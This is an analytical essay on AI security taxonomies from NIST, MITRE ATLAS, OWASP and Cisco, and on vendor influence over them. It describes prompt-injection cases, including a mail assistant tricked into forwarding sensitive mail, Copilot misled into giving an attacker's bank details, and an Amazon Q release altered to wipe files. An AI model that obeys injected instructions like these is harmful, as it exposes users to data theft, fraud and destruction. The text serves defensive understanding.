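Anderson and Fordyce worked for a company that sold defences against the attacks they described. They made up half the authors in 2024 and a third in 2025, and the 2025 edition cites Robust Intelligence's AI Firewall as an example of a detection product. A vendor benefits from being mentioned in a government document, whatever the document says about its product, and from a longer list of threats that customers might pay to counter.

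The passage does little to promote the firewall, which it names only in a citation, alongside a competing product from Arthur and free detectors from Meta. It warns that attackers can defeat such detectors, and that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it is meant to protect. A notice at the front of the report adds that mentioning a product doesn't mean NIST endorses it.

The report also cites a theoretical result that no model-based detector can block every forbidden output. Another result is that if training makes a bad behaviour rarer without removing it, some prompt can still bring it out. Vassilev and colleagues advise developers to assume that prompt injection will sometimes succeed and to limit the damage in advance, for example by giving a model that reads untrusted web pages fewer permissions than one that handles private data.

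The NIST report is more positive about testing, Robust Intelligence's other line of business. Testing before release can close off many routes of attack and make attacks harder. But it may miss weaknesses that someone with more time or luck would find, and the report recommends continuing to test after release. It also refers readers to the free testing tools Garak and PyRIT.

Public comment was a weaker safeguard than it may seem, because the 2023 draft, which was open for comment from 8 March to 30 September of that year, had no generative AI taxonomy. Outsiders therefore could not have objected to the passage about commercial prompt injection detectors. The other authors were probably a better check, since in 2025 they came from NIST, a university and two government AI institutes, none of which sold such products. The British institute's involvement also gave the taxonomy a second government's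 backing, though helping to write the document did not amount to adopting it.

The company's interest is clearer in its own publicity. In its announcement, Cisco recommends "deploying a real-time prompt injection detection solution for added security" but omits the warning that attackers can defeat the detector too.

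## The MITRE and OWASP lists of AI threats

MITRE's catalogue of AI threats describes attacks step by step for the security analysts who watch a company's systems for intruders. OWASP's list ranks ten risks for people who build applications on language models. Anderson's name is on the first version of MITRE's catalogue, but there is less evidence connecting him or his employers to OWASP's list.

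### The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix

In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, with contributions from eleven other organisations, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a public collection of attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues had recommended a similar collection in their survey.

The matrix is a table in the same format as ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks. TechTalks' *The security threat of adversarial machine learning is real* (2020) explains that each column is a tactic, or area of an attacker's activity, and each cell is a specific technique. For example, someone who wants to get past a spam filter might start with reconnaissance, by reading the maker's research papers. They might then build an imitation of the filter and test messages on it before sending a real one.

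According to Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), the familiar format meant analysts would not have to learn a new framework. Microsoft also drew on its own experience of attacking models, where it had found that stealing a model was usually a step towards evading it, and that attackers combined techniques aimed at models with ordinary ones such as phishing. Anderson described his early work at Microsoft in much the same way.

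MITRE included case studies with the matrix, including a misconfigured system at the facial recognition company Clearview AI, an exercise by Microsoft's red team, and Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse.

### How the matrix became ATLAS

MITRE renamed the matrix MITRE ATLAS in spring 2021. According to Eidson in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, MITRE wanted a stronger name that would encourage more people to adopt the matrix. When the website launched that June, ATLAS had 16 tactics, 30 techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). Fourteen of the tactics came from ATT&CK.

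The July 2026 data in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) also has 16 tactics, though four of them date from 2023 or later. It includes more than 50 case studies, and MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with 16 companies helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, with a focus on language models and agents.

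ATLAS labels each case study as either an incident or an exercise, which helps readers tell crime from research. In one incident, a man put photographs of himself in wigs on fake driving licences, then wore the same wigs in selfies to pass an automated identity check. He collected at least $3.4 million in Californian unemployment payments. The case illustrates the argument by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues that real attackers use simple methods.

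### What Anderson and his employers did for ATLAS

The contributor table in MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* lists Anderson second among 20 people from Microsoft, after Siva Kumar, without describing what each person did. The contacts for private questions were Siva Kumar and MITRE's Mikel Rodriguez, which suggests that they led the work. Anderson was still on MITRE's list of ATLAS contributors in March 2022, again under Microsoft. These lists support crediting him as a contributor to the original matrix, but not as the author of any particular part.

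Anderson's next employer, Robust Intelligence (2024), called itself "a founding member of MITRE ATLAS", but the company is on neither the 2020 table nor the 2022 list. The most likely explanation is that it was counting Anderson's work at Microsoft as its own.

Robust Intelligence has a small place in the MITRE catalogue. In March 2025 MITRE added a case study on the expired-domain attack from Anderson's paper with Carlini and others. It credited researchers from Robust Intelligence and four other organisations with carrying out the research, though someone else may have written the entry.

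Cisco is not among the 16 companies that Cunningham and Dotter thank for the recent expansion, although Microsoft is.

### The AI Risk Database

Robust Intelligence's clearest contribution to MITRE's work was a separate tool, the AI Risk Database. Developers often build on models they download from public sites such as Hugging Face, and few test a model first. The company launched the database in March 2023 as a free website where they could look up a model's known problems. It had test results and risk scores for more than 170,000 models, according to Robust Intelligence's *Introducing the AI Risk Database* (2023).

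Each model's entry listed its files, so users could see when several models shared a file. A scanner searched files in common formats for commands that could run hidden code. Outside researchers could report flaws, and other users could vote on the quality of their reports.

The company tested models for three kinds of risk. For security, it ran attacks that needed no access to a model's internals, such as replacing letters with lookalike characters. For fairness, it compared how a model treated different groups of people. For what it called operational risk, it made ordinary changes to the input, such as adding a typo or flipping a picture. It ran these tests only if a model's author had named a dataset and the company could find it, so many models probably went untested.

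Half of the image classifiers failed at least 38 percent of the tests with ordinary changes, and half failed at least 40 percent of the tests with attacks. The two sets of tests differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that many of these models were fragile even without an attacker. Language models did better, with half failing at least 14 percent of the tests with attacks on text.

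Robust Intelligence graded models "on a curve", against the other models it had tested, so an image classifier could fail more than a third of the ordinary tests and still be rated average. A good score helped a developer choose between two models but did not show that either was safe to use.

The file scans found less than the phrase "significant vulnerabilities" in the announcement's heading might suggest. They showed that this kind of attack was possible but did not catch anyone attempting one. Dozens of repositories contained files with unsafe or vulnerable components, but every suspicious command found by then appeared to be harmless or there for research and demonstration, and some of the demonstrations were the company's own.

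Robust Intelligence (2023) announced the partnership with MITRE that August, when the database covered more than 260,000 models. The partners published an enhanced version of the code and planned to eventually host the database alongside ATLAS. In MITRE's press release, Robust Intelligence's chief executive, Yaron Singer, called ATLAS "the ideal steward" for it. Indiana University was to add scans of the source code behind the models. According to the Kelley School of Business, that work began with a gift from Robust Intelligence.

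Probably no one still maintains the database. In February 2026 a page from its website was online at a MITRE address, so MITRE did host at least part of the site. But that page, Robust Intelligence's *Privacy Policy* (2023), still named the startup as the responsible company and gave April 2023 as the date of its last update. Cunningham and Dotter's account of the tools around ATLAS doesn't mention the database. Anyone who wants to use it would probably do better with the code, since MITRE's *AI Risk Database* includes the scanners and instructions for running a private copy.

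Cisco has continued the work on downloadable models in other projects. Cisco says that ClamAV, its free antivirus program, can now detect dangerous code in common model files, and that a service called Cerberus inspects models as they arrive on Hugging Face. A newer Cisco tool adds information about where a model came from and what its licence allows.

### How OWASP makes its Top 10

Volunteers propose the risks for OWASP's list. For the first edition, published in August 2023, they wrote up 43 possible risks and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. The second edition came out in November 2024 but is dated 2025.

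| Rank | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| 2 | Insecure output handling | Sensitive information disclosure |
| 3 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain |
| 4 | Model denial of service | Data and model poisoning |
| 5 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Improper output handling |
| 6 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency |
| 7 | Insecure plugin design | System prompt leakage |
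| 8 | Excessive agency | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
| 9 | Overreliance | Misinformation |
| 10 | Model theft | Unbounded consumption |

Some of these changes are mostly in name. Overreliance, for instance, became misinformation, which shifts the emphasis from the person who believes a false answer to the answer itself. Two entries were new in 2025. System prompt leakage is the exposure of hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. Vector and embedding weaknesses affect the databases that many applications search for relevant documents before they answer.

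The list includes both attacks, such as prompt injection, and design mistakes, such as excessive agency, where a developer gives a model more power than its task requires. This makes the list less tidy than NIST's taxonomy but arguably more useful to developers, who can't stop people from attacking but can decide what their application is able to do.

For the 2026 edition, OWASP checked its experts' opinions against thousands of real incidents. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which publishes the list, says it used the evidence to refine the ranking. Excessive agency now ranks third. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, said the experts' opinions matched the incident record most clearly on this risk.

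The rise makes sense because few applications in 2023 could do much besides produce text, whereas an agent can delete files or send money. In July 2025 someone added instructions to Amazon Q, a programming assistant, telling it to wipe users' files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version, and only a syntax error stopped the instructions from running, according to MITRE's case study. The added code was also meant to start the assistant in a mode that trusted every tool and ran without asking the user for confirmation.

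Checking the experts' votes against incidents is better than voting alone, but it favors risks that people notice, such as an agent deleting their files. People may never find out that someone has poisoned or copied a model, so fewer of those incidents will be counted. The experts' votes are still useful for those risks.

### A mail assistant that does too much

OWASP illustrates excessive agency with an assistant that summarises a user's incoming email. The assistant only needs to read messages, but the developer has connected it to the mailbox through a plugin that can also send them. An attacker emails the user a message containing hidden instructions. While summarising the message, the assistant follows the instructions, searching the mailbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. In the 2023 version of this example, the assistant sent spam instead.

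In the 2025 list, prompt injection (LLM01) applies directly to the email and excessive agency (LLM06) to the plugin. Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02) describes the result. NIST's index lists the attack as indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015). It has no number for the plugin's unnecessary power, because that is not an attack.

OWASP suggests three changes, any of which could stop the theft:

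1. The developer can use a plugin that has no function for sending mail.
2. The developer can give the assistant a login that permits only reading.
3. The application can require the user to review each message and press "send".

The second change is probably the most reliable, because the mail service would refuse to send anything even if the plugin had a function that the developer had overlooked. The third depends on the user's attention, and someone who approves dozens of messages a day may stop reading them. It suits an assistant that has to write replies, because the first two changes would make such an assistant useless. OWASP also mentions limiting how many messages the assistant can send in a given time, which would reduce the damage without preventing it.

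None of these changes stops the assistant from repeating false information in the email. In an exercise in August 2024, Zenity sent a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches the user's mail, a message containing the attacker's bank details and instructions to ignore other sources. According to MITRE, when the user asked for a supplier's bank details, Copilot gave the attacker's and cited the email in a way that made them look trustworthy. Copilot didn't need permission to send anything, because the user would have made the transfer. Restricting permissions limits what a manipulated assistant can do by itself, but users still need to confirm important facts independently.

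### Who took part in OWASP's list

Robust Intelligence said in February 2024 that it "regularly contributes" to OWASP's work, including the LLM Top 10. Anand Raghavan of Cisco has made a similar statement about his company, and Cisco engineer Omar Santos has a profile in the project's team pages. This evidence suggests that both companies took part, but it does not establish who wrote or reviewed any entry, or that Anderson worked on any edition.

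A company can be associated with the OWASP list in several ways. It can draft or review entries, which lets it change what developers read. It can also sponsor the project or praise the result without necessarily writing any of it. In its announcement of the 2026 edition, the OWASP GenAI Security Project names four new sponsors, including F5 and WitnessAI, and quotes praise from several security companies. One of them, Palo Alto Networks, says that it also contributed.

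The announcement doesn't mention Cisco. That doesn't rule out a contribution, since hundreds of experts took part and the announcement names only a few. But "contributes to OWASP" is too vague to support a claim of authorship. Anderson's credit for the NIST taxonomy is far stronger because he is a named author.

### Cisco's own taxonomy

In December 2025 Cisco published its own classification. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue that each public framework covers only part of the problem. Amy Chang was the lead author, and Anderson was not among her four co-authors.

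The taxonomy has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques for achieving them and 112 subtechniques. Its main addition is putting attacks and harmful content in one scheme. Chang and colleagues reason that the two often occur together, as when someone uses a jailbreak to make a model write malware. A tester could therefore try each kind of jailbreak against each kind of harmful content. Of the 112 subtechniques, 25 are categories of harmful content rather than kinds of attack.

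It also covers agents in detail. One supplementary list has 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. In one of the main taxonomy's examples, an attacker registers a malicious tool under the same name as a legitimate database tool, and agents send their queries to the wrong one. Another supplementary list has 22 supply chain threats, including the model file formats that NIST's 2025 edition dropped.

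Chang and colleagues compare Cisco's taxonomy with the public ones in a table of seven features. Cisco's gets "yes" for all seven, while ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists get one "yes" each. Cisco chose the features and did the marking. At least one mark, the "no" for ATLAS on multiple agents and tools, looks harsh. By November 2025 MITRE's entry on moving through a victim's systems already described AI agents as valuable targets, and MITRE has since added many case studies about agents.

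The report also compares only whole frameworks. Cisco relates some of its objectives to laws such as the EU's AI Act, but the report has no table matching each technique to its nearest equivalent in NIST, ATLAS or OWASP, so readers have to do this themselves. The mail assistant case, for example, would be classified as AITech-1.2 (indirect prompt injection), followed by AISubtech-8.2.3 (data exfiltration via agent tooling).

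Even within the report, some of Cisco's codes have more than one name. AITech-1.3 is "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection" in the main text and "Goal Manipulation" in the appendix. OB-005 is "System Manipulation" in one place and "Persistence" in the other. Chang and colleagues want organisations to use the taxonomy when they exchange incident reports, but two companies using different pages could give the same code to different attacks. The appendix refers readers to an online version for the latest list, which is safer to use.

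The best argument for the taxonomy is its detail. A team testing an agent needs more than ten headings, and the 2025 NIST edition gave agents only two paragraphs. A company can also revise its own scheme without waiting for a committee. But Chang and colleagues complain that security guidance is fragmented, and another scheme adds to this unless people can easily translate it into the others. Cisco also sells products that test for these threats, so it has the same interest in a long list that it had in NIST's.

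On balance, the taxonomy is useful as a checklist for testing, but the public frameworks are better for reporting incidents to outsiders. A published table matching the taxonomy's terms to theirs would remove much of this drawback. OWASP already has such a table, called a crosswalk, for its own guidance. Its 2026 Top 10 also expands its references to NIST, ATLAS and CWE, a catalogue of common software weaknesses.
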